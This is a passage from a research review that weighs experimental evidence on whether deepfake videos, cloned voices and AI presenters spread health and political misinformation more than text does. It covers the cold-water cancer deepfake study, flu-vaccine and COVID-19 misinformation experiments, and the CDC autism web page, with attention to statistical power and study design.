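Participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents already thought poorly of them. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, although they found it no more believable the second time. By the end of the week, opinions of the politicians had mostly recovered in both countries.

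*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 Americans and Dutch people. Participants found the deepfakes much more credible when her words were plausible, but the implausible versions did more harm to her standing.

A less credible clip can do more damage, even when viewers respond rationally, if its content is much worse. For example, a viewer might rate Pelosi 4 points lower if she were certain that Pelosi had praised the rioters. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the clip is real, it is reasonable to rate Pelosi 0.4 points lower. A milder remark might lower the rating by only half a point if it were real, so even if the viewer thinks that clip is as likely real as fake, the reasonable penalty is 0.25 points.

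Partial belief probably doesn't explain all the damage, though. Petrova reports that fact-checks made people in the Communication Research study even less likely to believe the videos, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. If the damage came only from suspicion that the videos were real, reducing that suspicion should have reduced the damage. Perhaps people still associate the politician's face with something unpleasant after they stop believing the video.

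Viewers can also give a deepfake a low credibility rating because they distrust the speaker rather than the footage. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked people to write down their thoughts after watching one of three deepfakes of Pelosi, and analysed 601 responses. In the plausible one, she calls for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together. People who distrusted it mostly thought Pelosi was insincere. Viewers more often doubted the footage itself in the implausible versions, where she attacks her own party or praises the other side. A viewer who thinks Pelosi is lying still believes she said the words, so the deepfake has fooled that viewer despite the low rating.

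Some Austrians rated the deepfake's credibility well above the average of 2.73, and they alone could have raised the whole group's average belief about von der Leyen. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether credibility accounted for the fakes' effect on that belief and found no sign that it did. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and they present it as tentative.

They also mention the sleeper effect, but it is unlikely to explain their results, because half the participants finished the entire survey in under nine minutes, too soon to have forgotten their doubts. It also does not fit the Communication Research study, where the damage shrank over the week instead of growing.

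The clearest evidence that a video can influence people who think it is fake comes from Clark and Lewandowsky. In their first experiment, 75 people read a warning that the bribery video was a deepfake, and 52 of them said afterwards that they thought it was one. Those 52 rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was −0.40 among people who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out by noise. When asked for their reasons, 28 of the 52 relied on what he had said in the video.

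This may overstate what happens in real life. The official was fictional, and the participants knew nothing else about the case. Some may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to interpret, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### From politicians to medical claims

A political deepfake usually attacks the person it depicts. If it shows Pelosi saying something her supporters hate, they can think less of her without agreeing with the statement. The Tam video instead uses her good name to make people believe a claim about vaccines. To sell the clot remedy, it has to make viewers believe that claim at least a little. The finding that a deepfake can ruin a reputation even when viewers doubt it therefore does not show that a doubted deepfake can spread a medical falsehood.

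The beliefs that political deepfakes left unchanged are a better but imperfect guide. The Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the Capitol riot, and the von der Leyen video did not change what Austrians thought about EU rules. By analogy, a viewer might conclude that Tam has turned against vaccines without concluding that vaccines cause clots. But few people regard Pelosi as an authority on whether a riot was justified, and the von der Leyen clip never mentioned EU benefits. Tam, by contrast, is an authority on vaccines, and in her video she states the medical claim outright.

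In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by testing a factual claim about someone other than the speaker. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Everyone read a report of the accident that did not identify the driver. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a podcast guest saying she saw a local politician driving. These participants were more convinced of his guilt than people who had read only the report, even when they had been warned that the video was probably a deepfake.

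In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. People who heard the first introduction were more convinced that the politician was guilty, but the two groups were equally inclined to think the video was a deepfake. This result is relevant to the invented doctors on Facebook, whom nobody knows by reputation. However, it doesn't show how much a medical title helps, because the fraud convictions may explain most of the difference between the groups.

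Spearing and colleagues did not test a written version of the accusation, so a sentence in the accident report might have been just as damaging as the deepfake. Their participants had no earlier opinion about the politician and no other suspect. Most adults already have a view on vaccines, and many have a doctor they can ask, so a single video would probably influence them less.

Damage to a health official's reputation could still affect health indirectly. If supporters lose the most trust, as they did in the Communication Research study, a deepfake of Tam might weaken her influence over the people who usually follow her advice. That harm might pass within days after a single viewing, or last longer if people keep seeing such videos. The political experiments measured what people thought of the speaker, but not whether they stopped listening to that speaker.

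## Experiments with false health claims in video, audio and text

The political experiments do not show whether a fake doctor can give people a false belief about illness. Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, tested this with the claim that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. They wanted a topic unrelated to party politics or COVID-19 vaccination, so that existing loyalties would not affect the answers. Their study is the most direct comparison so far between a health deepfake and the same false claim in writing.

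### Cold water and cancer

In May 2021 Lee and Hameleers recruited 308 American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to see one of three Facebook posts. One group of 105 read a post from an invented outlet, Medical News, that attributed a false health claim to Dr Sarah Jones, an invented World Health Organization (WHO) expert. Another 103 saw a post from the same outlet with a 38-second video of Dr Jones making the claim. The control group of 100 saw an accurate post about a meteor shower with a short BBC clip. All the posts had the same numbers of likes, comments and shares.

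Dr Jones was really a research assistant. The researchers filmed her and used face-swapping software to give her the face of a real doctor from a medical video on YouTube.

Afterwards everyone rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree): that cold drinks after meals can cause severe diseases like cancer, that hot water is better than cold after a meal, and that cold water causes digestive problems. Each person's misperception score was the average of the three ratings. People who had seen the false claim also said how willing they were to look for more information and check it.

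The misperception score averaged 3.10 in the deepfake group, 2.63 in the text group and 2.41 in the control group. All three averages are below the midpoint of 4, so people who watched the deepfake still disagreed with the claim on average, but less firmly than the other groups did. Lee and Hameleers had also predicted that the deepfake would make people less inclined to check the claim, but willingness to fact-check averaged 4.68 in both groups.

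Only one of the three statements mentions cancer, so a video that only convinced people that cold water is bad for digestion would also have raised the score. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, but the combined score can't show how many came to fear cancer. The study measured a misperception but no health intention, such as whether anyone planned to give up cold drinks.

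### How firm the difference is

The table compares the groups in pairs. The p values are those Lee and Hameleers report. The standardised effects and intervals are calculated from their reported averages and standard deviations, without adjusting for people's prior beliefs.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standardised effect | 95% interval for the gap | p, adjusted for prior beliefs | p, unadjusted |
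|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake and control | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.21 to 1.17 | .002 | .010 |
| Deepfake and text | 0.47 | 0.27 | −0.01 to 0.95 | .048 | .122 |
| Text and control | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.21 to 0.65 | .82 | 1.00 |

A p value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two posts had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so Lee and Hameleers used the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies each p value by three.

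The deepfake clearly raised misperceptions compared with the meteor shower post. Its advantage over text is much less certain, because it was significant only after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. Before showing participants a post, they had asked them how true they thought four claims about cancer were, including the cold-water claim. The earlier answers predicted the later ones fairly well (a correlation of .56). Subtracting the part of each score that prior belief predicted removed some of the random variation that can hide a difference between groups.

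Adjusting in this way is legitimate and common. The adjustment barely changed the gap, which stayed just under half a point, but it made the estimate more precise. Still, a p value of .048 that depends on the adjustment is weak evidence.

The small size of the groups adds to the doubt. Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. In a simple comparison of two groups of *n* people each, a standardised effect *d* produces an average test statistic of about *d* × √(*n*/2), and the result is significant if the statistic exceeds 1.96. With an effect of 0.27 and about 104 people per group, the average is 0.27 × 7.2, or about 1.95, so power is about 50% and about half of such experiments would miss the effect.

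Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each group. For an effect of 0.27, that is about 215 per group, roughly twice as many as in this study. Adjusting for prior beliefs, which explain about 31% of the variation in scores, lowers the requirement to about 150. With the study's actual group sizes, the adjustment raises the power of a single comparison to about 65%, but the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.39, which brings the power back to around 50%.

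These calculations assume that the true effect equals the observed one, but it may well be smaller. Wittenberg and colleagues found only a small persuasive advantage for genuine video in much larger samples. If the true effect were half the observed size, a simple comparison with 104 people per group would detect it only about one time in six. Those detections would also exaggerate the effect, because groups of this size can't produce a significant result unless the observed effect is at least 0.27. Detecting the smaller effect reliably would take about 860 people per group. Lee and Hameleers mention the study's limited power and call for a larger, more representative sample.

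The groups were also too small to show that the written claim had no effect. The interval for text against control extends to 0.65 points, so the text's effect may have been almost as large as the deepfake's apparent effect.

### What the video added

Even if the gap is real, the study can't show that AI caused it, because no group saw the research assistant make the claim without the face swap. Participants presumably knew neither her nor the doctor whose face replaced hers, so there is little reason to think the swap made Dr Jones more convincing. An ordinary film of the assistant in a white coat might have had the same effect.

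The clip is a deepfake because it uses a real doctor's face, but it calls her by an invented name and so does not use her reputation. In this respect it resembles the invented doctors on Facebook more than the Tam video. It gives viewers a medical title, a well-known organisation and someone who looks like a doctor.

The video also differed from the text in ways that have little to do with moving pictures. It opened with the false statement in writing, next to Dr Jones's WHO affiliation and a photograph of her in a white gown, and then showed an interview in which she explained the claim in much the same terms as the text post. Viewers therefore encountered the claim twice, and the repetition or the photograph might account for some of the gap. Viewing time might matter too, since the video lasted 38 seconds and participants could move on from any post after 20.

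Two more groups would help separate these explanations. One would read the text beside the photograph of Dr Jones, to test whether the video's movement and sound raised misperceptions any further. The other would watch the research assistant deliver the same words without the face swap, to test whether the use of AI made a difference.

The fake dates from 2021, and its flaws could have had the opposite effect, making the gap too small. Wegmann and colleagues found that flaws in a synthetic face and voice made a speaker seem less vivid and less credible.

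Like many of the political experiments, the study also relied on a single clip, and adding participants would not fix this. The claim may be unusually easy to spread, because few Americans have probably thought much about drinking cold water after dinner, and avoiding it is easy. By contrast, most Americans already have an opinion about vaccines.

Lee and Hameleers also asked participants how hard they try to reach accurate conclusions about health, for instance by consulting several sources. Among people who scored well above average, misperceptions averaged 3.41 after the deepfake and 2.51 after the text. Among those who scored well below average, the averages were almost the same (2.80 and 2.74).

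The researchers suggest that people who think of themselves as careful may treat a video as good evidence. This is plausible, but the questions measured how careful people say they are, which may differ from how carefully they judge a claim. The researchers also made no prediction about this trait, and the interaction was only just significant (p = .04).

The answers about fact-checking showed a similar pattern. According to the paper's abstract, the deepfake discouraged fact-checking among people who found cancer prevention highly relevant to themselves. Their willingness to check was lower after the deepfake (4.75) than after the text (5.25). But among people who found the subject less relevant, it was higher after the deepfake (4.62) than after the text (3.96). These differences cancelled out, so the overall averages were the same.

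### The flu vaccine and anxiety

Lee, Hameleers and Shin (2024), in *The emotional effects of multimodal disinformation*, tested false information about the flu vaccine on 413 people. Some read it as text, some saw the text with an image or a video, and the rest were a control group. They measured anxiety as well as misperceptions, because a frightening message might change beliefs through emotion rather than argument.

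They concluded that anxiety was an important reason why disinformation raised misperceptions. The video raised misperceptions both directly and by making people anxious. It also narrowed the difference in anxiety between people who considered the issue relevant to themselves and those who did not, possibly because it alarmed people who would otherwise have paid little attention.

Lee and colleagues summarise these results by comparing the video with the control group, and give no direct test of video against text. That comparison supports the conclusion that a false video about the flu vaccine can mislead people, but not that it misleads them more than the written claim. Lee and Hameleers later described the flu video as having a stronger effect than the text or the image. However, a video can differ significantly from a control group when text does not, even if the video and the text do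 not differ significantly from each other. This happened in Lee and Hameleers' cancer experiment before they adjusted for prior beliefs. The deepfake differed significantly from the control (p = .010) and the text did not (p = 1.00), but the difference between the deepfake and the text was not significant (p = .122).

The role of anxiety is also less certain than the effect of the posts. Random assignment decided which post people saw, but not how anxious they became. Believing that a vaccine is harmful can make someone anxious, so the false belief may have caused the anxiety instead of the other way round. To find out, an experimenter could have the same speaker make the same false claim calmly to one group and with alarm to another, check that only the second group became more anxious, and see whether its beliefs changed more.

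The two experiments are not independent evidence, because they are part of one larger project and share participants. The people in the cancer study had already seen false articles about vaccines in the earlier experiment, which may have made them more suspicious or more tired. Anything unusual about this group, such as unusual trust in video, could also have affected both results.

Lee and Shin also ran one of the two experiments in the review by Ching and colleagues that found deepfakes more credible than text. Much of the evidence for this difference therefore comes from a small group of collaborators, and a replication by another team would be more useful than another study by the same one.

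### Fake voices for and against vaccination

Monahhova and colleagues used AI-generated recordings of famous people in an experiment published in *NeuroImage* in 2026. According to HSE University in Moscow, the 61 participants listened to recordings of two well-known people, a doctor who supports vaccination and an actress who opposes it. At one point each contradicted their real position. The doctor said that COVID-19 vaccinations were unnecessary, and the actress stressed that people needed them.

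The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. When the speakers contradicted themselves, the recordings showed an N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after something with an unexpected meaning. It is stronger when the mismatch is greater.

Listeners evidently noticed that the words did not fit the speaker. This does not show that they recognised a fake, since a genuine recording of the doctor changing sides should surprise them just as much. The actress's unexpected statement in favour of vaccination produced the same response, so the response is not specific to false claims.

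The experiment also can't show whether a cloned voice affects people more or less than writing, because it didn't present the same statements as text. People produce an N400 to unexpected things they read as well as hear, so a written quotation from the doctor might have produced a similar response. A text group would show whether the voice made the contradiction more noticeable. The researchers would also have to compare what listeners and readers believed about vaccines afterwards to learn whether the voice made the claim more persuasive, since a surprised person may either reject a statement or take it as important news.

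The fake warning from Tam would probably surprise people in the same way if they know she supports vaccines, whereas an invented doctor has no known position to contradict.

### Newer experiments with AI presenters

Several recent trials have tested AI-generated health videos, mostly with accurate advice. They are still relevant to false claims because they can show whether people respond differently to a synthetic presenter than to a real one, or to video than to text. The results may not carry over to false advice, which people may have more reason to resist.

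*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, a 2026 paper with two randomised experiments, compares AI avatars with a real speaker, a comparison the cancer study lacked. In the first experiment, people watched instructions for looking after themselves following dental treatment. Their intention to follow the instructions averaged 6.52 when a real person spoke and 6.53 when a lifelike AI avatar did. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.19 to 0.21, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. An animated avatar did slightly worse, at 6.27, a standardised effect of 0.28.

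The advice therefore worked equally well from a realistic synthetic presenter and a real one. If the same is true of false advice, AI mainly makes convincing presenters cheaper. But the test was easy, because almost everyone intended to follow the dental instructions and had no obvious reason to resist them.

The experiment also measured people's response to the advice separately from their opinion of the dentist. Viewers told in advance that a video was AI-generated were less willing to return to the same dentist than people who had watched a real person, but the disclosure had no significant overall effect on their intention to follow the instructions. As with the political deepfakes, distrust of the source did not necessarily lead people to reject the message.

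*AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers*, a 2026 pilot trial, compared an AI avatar video with a written handout. Both gave health care workers instructions meant for patients recovering from surgery. The two groups' scores on a ten-question quiz did not differ significantly, but the video group did better on engagement, perceived clarity and information retention. The quiz was a poor test of the formats because many participants scored near the maximum, as is unsurprising for health workers asked about basic aftercare. The higher engagement fits Rand's suggestion that video may attract more attention in a feed.

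Another possible advantage of AI is that it can match the presenter to the audience. A field study from September 2026, *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, tested this with 434 women with low literacy. The researchers collected false beliefs about women's health from interviews with doctors and generated videos to correct them. In one version the presenter looked like a member of the viewer's community, and in the other she was culturally neutral. A control group rated the same beliefs without watching a video.

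On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means completely rejecting the misinformation, the matched presenter improved scores within the session by 0.12 points and the neutral one by 0.06. Both gains are small. Both presenters were synthetic, so the difference between them measures the effect of matching, not of AI, and a real woman from the community might have done as well. But AI makes it cheap to produce a different presenter for every community, and people who spread false claims can do the same.

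The study had no text group, and one might not have made much sense for these women, because comparing video with text assumes an audience that can choose between them. For people who read with difficulty, video may matter more because it reaches them at all than because it persuades better than text. The experiments with American Facebook users can't measure this advantage, because their participants could read the text.

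AI can also make false text more persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants more often rated false tweets as true when the language model GPT-3 had written them than when people had. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models write much better. A study that compares a new deepfake with a human-written post might therefore overstate what video adds, since anyone able to make the deepfake could also use AI to write the post.

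### Which experiments measured an act

None of these experiments with false health claims measured health behaviour. The cancer study measured beliefs and willingness to fact-check, the flu study measured anxiety and beliefs, and the HSE study recorded brain responses. The newer trials with accurate videos measured knowledge, beliefs or intentions. *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how credible participants found the doctors, a judgement that comes before any change in belief or behaviour.

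Ching and colleagues found the same gap across deepfake research. None of the 22 studies they reviewed measured vaccine uptake or any other real-life behaviour, and most went no further than asking whether people would share a clip. In October 2026 Baydili and colleagues still found very little evidence linking medical deepfakes to lasting changes in behaviour or to patient harm. They caution that relevant studies may exist outside the literature they reviewed.

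*Video and Infographic Messages From Primary Care Physicians and Influenza Vaccination Rates* measured whether patients actually got a flu vaccine. The trial compared videos from doctors with an infographic and with usual care. For the videos, 21 doctors at UCLA Health in California each spoke for under a minute, encouraging their patients to get vaccinated. Researchers gave them a sample script and asked them to sound caring and upbeat and to look straight into the camera. Patients received a link through the health system's online portal. Because the doctors were real and their advice was sound, the results can't show whether a false video would put people off getting vaccinated.

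A similar trial with fakes would be difficult partly because it would need so many people. Suppose that 50% of people get vaccinated after reading a false claim and 48% after watching it as a deepfake. An experiment would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A health system can send accurate messages to that many patients and look up who received the vaccine, but it can't ethically send them false messages.

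Purchases would be easier to study, and many of the fakes in circulation are made to sell something. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an investigation by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 1,000 deepfake health videos on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024. The videos promoted over 40 supplements for problems such as diabetes, joint pain and poor eyesight. Another operation used the likeness of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of child health, to sell menopause supplements.

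A researcher could give participants a few dollars to keep or spend in an online shop that stocks a harmless supplement. Before shopping, one group would read an exaggerated claim about the product, a second would watch an actor make the claim, and a third would watch a deepfake of the same speech. Everyone would get a correction and a refund before leaving. If 10% bought the supplement after the text and 13% after the deepfake, about 1,800 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

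## What text misinformation does to vaccination

The effect of false written claims is the baseline that synthetic media would have to exceed. Most experiments on these claims measure intention to get vaccinated, and they use social media posts or news headlines, some with an ordinary photograph. Evidence about vaccine uptake comes mainly from studies that compare places or periods instead of randomly assigned groups.

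### Five posts about a future vaccine

In September 2020, when COVID-19 vaccines were still in development, Sahil Loomba and colleagues surveyed 8,001 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Dunning describes the design in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. In each country, 3,000 people saw false claims that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and 1,000 saw accurate information about a COVID-19 vaccine. Before and after showing them this material, the researchers asked participants how willing they were to accept a vaccine.

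At the start, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine. Misinformation lowered those shares by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so misinformation fairly clearly had some effect.

A 6-point drop in "definitely" answers does not mean that 6% fewer people would get vaccinated. In both countries, around 30% of participants were unsure but leaned towards yes. Someone who moved from "definitely" to "leaning yes" counts towards the drop but might well still get vaccinated.

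If the accurate information shown to the control group made people more willing to be vaccinated, the difference between the groups reflects both the harm of the false posts and the benefit of the true ones.

de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, raise another objection. Each participant in the misinformation group saw five posts, and after every one the researchers asked whether it had made them less inclined to get vaccinated. They also asked whether participants agreed with the post, trusted it, would check it and would share it. Those repeated questions may have contributed to the drop. A person who has just said several times that a post put her off may feel she ought to report a lower intention at the end.

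Dunning reports that misinformation was more strongly associated with lower intentions to vaccinate when it sounded scientific. A written post can apparently have some of the authority of science without showing a fake doctor.

### One story at a time

Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy tested smaller amounts of misinformation in *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* (2021), a preregistered experiment with 3,746 people. Greene explains in Nieman Lab's *Does reading fake news actually change people's behavior?* (2021) that in May 2020 they recruited readers of an Irish news website and showed each of them four true stories about the pandemic and two of four invented ones. According to the invented stories, coffee might protect against the virus, chilli peppers might ease the symptoms, drug companies were hiding a vaccine's side effects, and people linked to the data firm Cambridge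 Analytica had developed Ireland's forthcoming contact-tracing app. Those who had not seen a particular invented story could serve as its control group.

People who read the story about the app were, on average, 5% less willing to download it. This does not mean that one person in 20 changed their mind. De Saint Laurent and colleagues report that the vaccine story made no significant difference to vaccination intentions.

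Some participants falsely remembered having heard the app story before, and they were 7% less likely to say they would download the app than people who had read the story but had no false memory of it. But the false memories weren't randomly assigned, and people who already distrusted the app may have been quicker to think they had heard something bad about it.

Greene and Murphy then joined Constance de Saint Laurent and Karen Hegarty to study vaccines in three preregistered experiments in June and July 2021. Vaccines were available by then, and the researchers recruited unvaccinated people. In the first experiment, 1,269 participants each saw three headlines. One group's headlines included one invented anti-vaccine story, such as one claiming that a former Pfizer employee had died in a suspicious crash just before revealing dangerous side effects. A second group's included one invented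 pro-vaccine story, and a third group saw only neutral, true news. The researchers had piloted the invented headlines and kept those that people in the pilot thought most likely to affect behaviour.

Participants then rated their agreement with "I intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine" from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.99 after the anti-vaccine headline, 4.96 after neutral news and 5.01 after the pro-vaccine headline. The 95% interval for the difference between the anti-vaccine and neutral groups is about −0.3 to +0.3 points, which is consistent with only a small effect in either direction. The table divides the results by the opinion of COVID-19 vaccines that participants reported before the study.

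| Earlier opinion | Anti-vaccine headline | Neutral news | Pro-vaccine headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 1.84 | 1.78 | 2.01 |
| Neutral | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.58 |
| For | 6.64 | 6.60 | 6.65 |

Opponents already scored close to the bottom of the scale, so their scores could hardly fall further. Supporters' scores could have fallen a long way but didn't, and neither did the scores of people with no strong opinion.

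The second experiment replaced the invented headlines with true ones, such as a headline about rare clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Headlines unfavourable to vaccines again made no significant difference, so the result was not limited to false headlines, or to invented ones that nobody found convincing.

The third experiment, with 1,548 people, tested repetition by showing some participants the same invented headline twice, two to four days apart. Repetition raised the average accuracy rating of the anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56 on a five-point scale, a standardised effect of 0.33, but did not lower intentions to get vaccinated. If anything, people who saw an anti-vaccine headline were slightly more willing than people who saw neutral news (4.75 against 4.51, after adjustment for earlier opinions).

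The paper attributes the only significant increase to the pro-vaccine headlines, whose average was 4.66. But the reported test result fits the averages and standard errors of the anti-vaccine group, so the paper probably mixed up the two labels. Either way, the increase is tiny, and the researchers' further analysis favoured no effect.

The headlines became more believable and intentions to vaccinate did not change, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that belief has no effect on intentions. Even after two viewings, the average rating stayed below the midpoint of 3 ("I don't know"), so most people had not come to believe the headline. De Saint Laurent and colleagues also report no correlation between how accurate participants found a false headline and how much they wanted the vaccine. That calculation appears to pool the anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine headlines, because the number of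 people in it matches the two groups combined. Believing an anti-vaccine story should go with lower intentions and believing a pro-vaccine story with higher ones, so two real relationships could have cancelled out.

### Why one study found a drop and another did not

The number of posts participants saw may explain much of the disagreement. If willingness follows a bell curve, the drop that Loomba and colleagues found amounts to about 0.16 standard deviations. If each of the five posts contributed equally, one post would shift intentions by about 0.03 standard deviations, and an experiment would need more than 15,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. De Saint Laurent and colleagues had about 420 per group in their first experiment, so both results can be right. They suggest that the danger may come from sustained exposure to false news rather than isolated encounters.

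Another possible explanation is that misinformation affects people more when they are forming an attitude than when they already have one. In September 2020 there was no actual vaccine to form an attitude about, whereas by June 2021 people had heard months of argument. The contact-tracing app fits this explanation because it was new and few people could have had a settled view of it. Greene and Murphy's vaccine story fits less well, because it made no significant difference in May 2020, when the vaccine was as hypothetical as it was for Loomba's participants.

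A single text can have an effect when its subject is entirely unfamiliar. In *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, Jolley and Douglas (2014) gave people material that either supported or refuted anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, then asked whether they would vaccinate a fictitious child. Those who read the supporting material were less willing than both those who read the refutation and a control group. The control group makes this result easier to interpret than that of Loomba and colleagues, who used accurate vaccine information as their comparison.

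In a more recent experiment, 332 British adults were asked to imagine a pandemic of an invented virus, COVID-66. Half of them saw five social media posts against the vaccine, modelled on real COVID-19 misinformation, and the others saw none. Everyone estimated their chance of getting vaccinated before and after, in bands of ten percentage points. The average fell by 0.31 bands among those who saw the posts and by 0.06 among those who didn't, so the posts lowered the stated chance by about 2.5 percentage points.

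The reported standardised effect of 0.24 is not comparable with Loomba and colleagues' 0.16, because it divides the difference by the spread of people's changes in intention, and most people barely changed. Dividing by the spread of the intentions themselves, as the other studies do, gives an effect of about 0.07.

### Beliefs about what other people will do

The COVID-66 experiment also tested whether misinformation could affect people's vaccination intentions even if they didn't believe it. Under the theory of planned behaviour, intentions depend partly on what people think others do and expect. Someone who sees five posts against a vaccine might doubt all five and still conclude that many people will refuse it.

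Participants therefore estimated how many others in the experiment would choose to get vaccinated. The average estimate fell slightly among those who saw the posts and rose slightly in the control group, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points. Their beliefs about whether most others thought vaccines were safe did not change significantly. In a statistical analysis of how the posts might have lowered intention, the changed expectation about other people's choices accounted for about 40% of the drop. The 95% interval for that share of the effect only just excluded zero.

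The 40% figure is weak evidence about cause because the influence may run the other way, as with anxiety in the flu vaccine experiment. People tend to guess that others think as they do, so a participant's own intention may have fallen first and led her to assume that others had become more doubtful too. The question was also about other people in the experiment, and she could reasonably expect that they, unlike her neighbours, had just read the same posts.

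Directly changing how common people think vaccination is gives a better test. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* reports an experiment in Kazakhstan that included 1,420 parents. Some participants read messages about how many local residents, fellow citizens or members of their religious community vaccinate. None of these messages significantly affected vaccination intentions. But the messages were encouraging, and learning that others accept a vaccine may matter less than learning that others refuse it.

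If misinformation affects vaccination by changing people's sense of which way public opinion is moving, it can do so in any format. A deepfake of Theresa Tam would have this effect to the extent that viewers took the clip, or the comments below it, as a sign of that movement. A widely shared written post gives the same sign.

### The health agency's own web page

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had given the scientific consensus that there is no link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* attributes the revision to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine advocate. According to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the new page calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled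 out the possibility. That wording is misleading but not flatly false, because no number of studies could rule out every conceivable link.

Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and three colleagues tested both versions on 2,989 American adults and published the results in *Science* in April 2026. One group read the old statement, another read the new one and a third read neither. People who read the new statement thought side effects were more likely, worried more about safety and were less willing to get vaccinated. The effect was similar regardless of their politics.

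The new wording also reduced readers' trust in the CDC, which published it. *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, from the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine, reports that these readers agreed more with habits of reasoning typical of science denial, such as citing studies selectively or demanding impossible standards of proof.

The old statement may account for part of the gap between the two, because the researchers concluded that it tends to increase vaccination intentions. The published accounts give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they do not show whether one official page has as large an effect as Loomba and colleagues' five posts.

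The experiment shows that a few sentences on a government website can create a false impression that lowers vaccination intentions, without images, audio or video. By contrast, de Saint Laurent and colleagues' invented headlines, which had no named source, had no such effect. The CDC's name may explain the difference, but the two studies also differed in the claim, the date and the country, and with about 1,000 people per group, Böhm's team could detect smaller effects.

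Böhm's team also did not vary the source, since all the statements came from the CDC. An experimenter could measure the effect of the CDC's name by showing the new wording to one group as the CDC's and to another as an anonymous post. Comparing the first group with a third that watched a CDC official say the same words would measure the effect of video.

The Kazakh experiment did vary the messenger, and its results suggest that official endorsements do not always persuade. In the control group, 76% of parents intended to vaccinate. An endorsement by the president, the country's senior Muslim cleric or its chief sanitary doctor lowered intentions by 6 or 7 percentage points, although the doctor's effect was only marginally significant.

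American surveys also suggest that public trust in an official name can change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports a survey of 1,006 adults in the days after the web page changed. If the CDC and the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, gave conflicting advice on vaccine safety, 35% would side with the doctors and 16% with the CDC. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), half of Americans trusted the CDC, while 70% trusted their local public health agency. A forged statement from a local health officer, whether written or on video, might therefore do more damage than one from a national agency.

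The information in a text can matter as much as who endorses it. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2022, information about how contagious COVID-19 was, the coming holiday surge and how well the booster worked raised intentions to get a booster by more than eight points. The gain was similar for Republicans and Democrats, and larger than the loss that Loomba and colleagues measured after five false posts. However, the participants had already accepted earlier doses, so they were probably easy to persuade.

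### Places with more misinformation

To find out whether misinformation lowers vaccine uptake as well as people's intentions to get vaccinated, researchers have mostly compared areas where more of it circulates with areas where less does.

The American Psychological Association's statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes a study of American counties in early 2021. The amount of vaccine misinformation that a county's Twitter users shared predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, found four studies that linked misinformation to lower uptake. *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, a submission to a parliamentary committee by van der Linden, Roozenbeek and colleagues, reports that British regions where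 people do worse on a test of spotting misinformation have lower vaccination rates.

In the county study, the posts came before the hesitancy, which makes it less likely that hesitancy caused the posts, but something else could have caused both. For instance, a true news report about rare clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine could prompt a burst of false posts within hours and make people hesitate within days. The county would then show the same pattern even if nobody there had read the posts.

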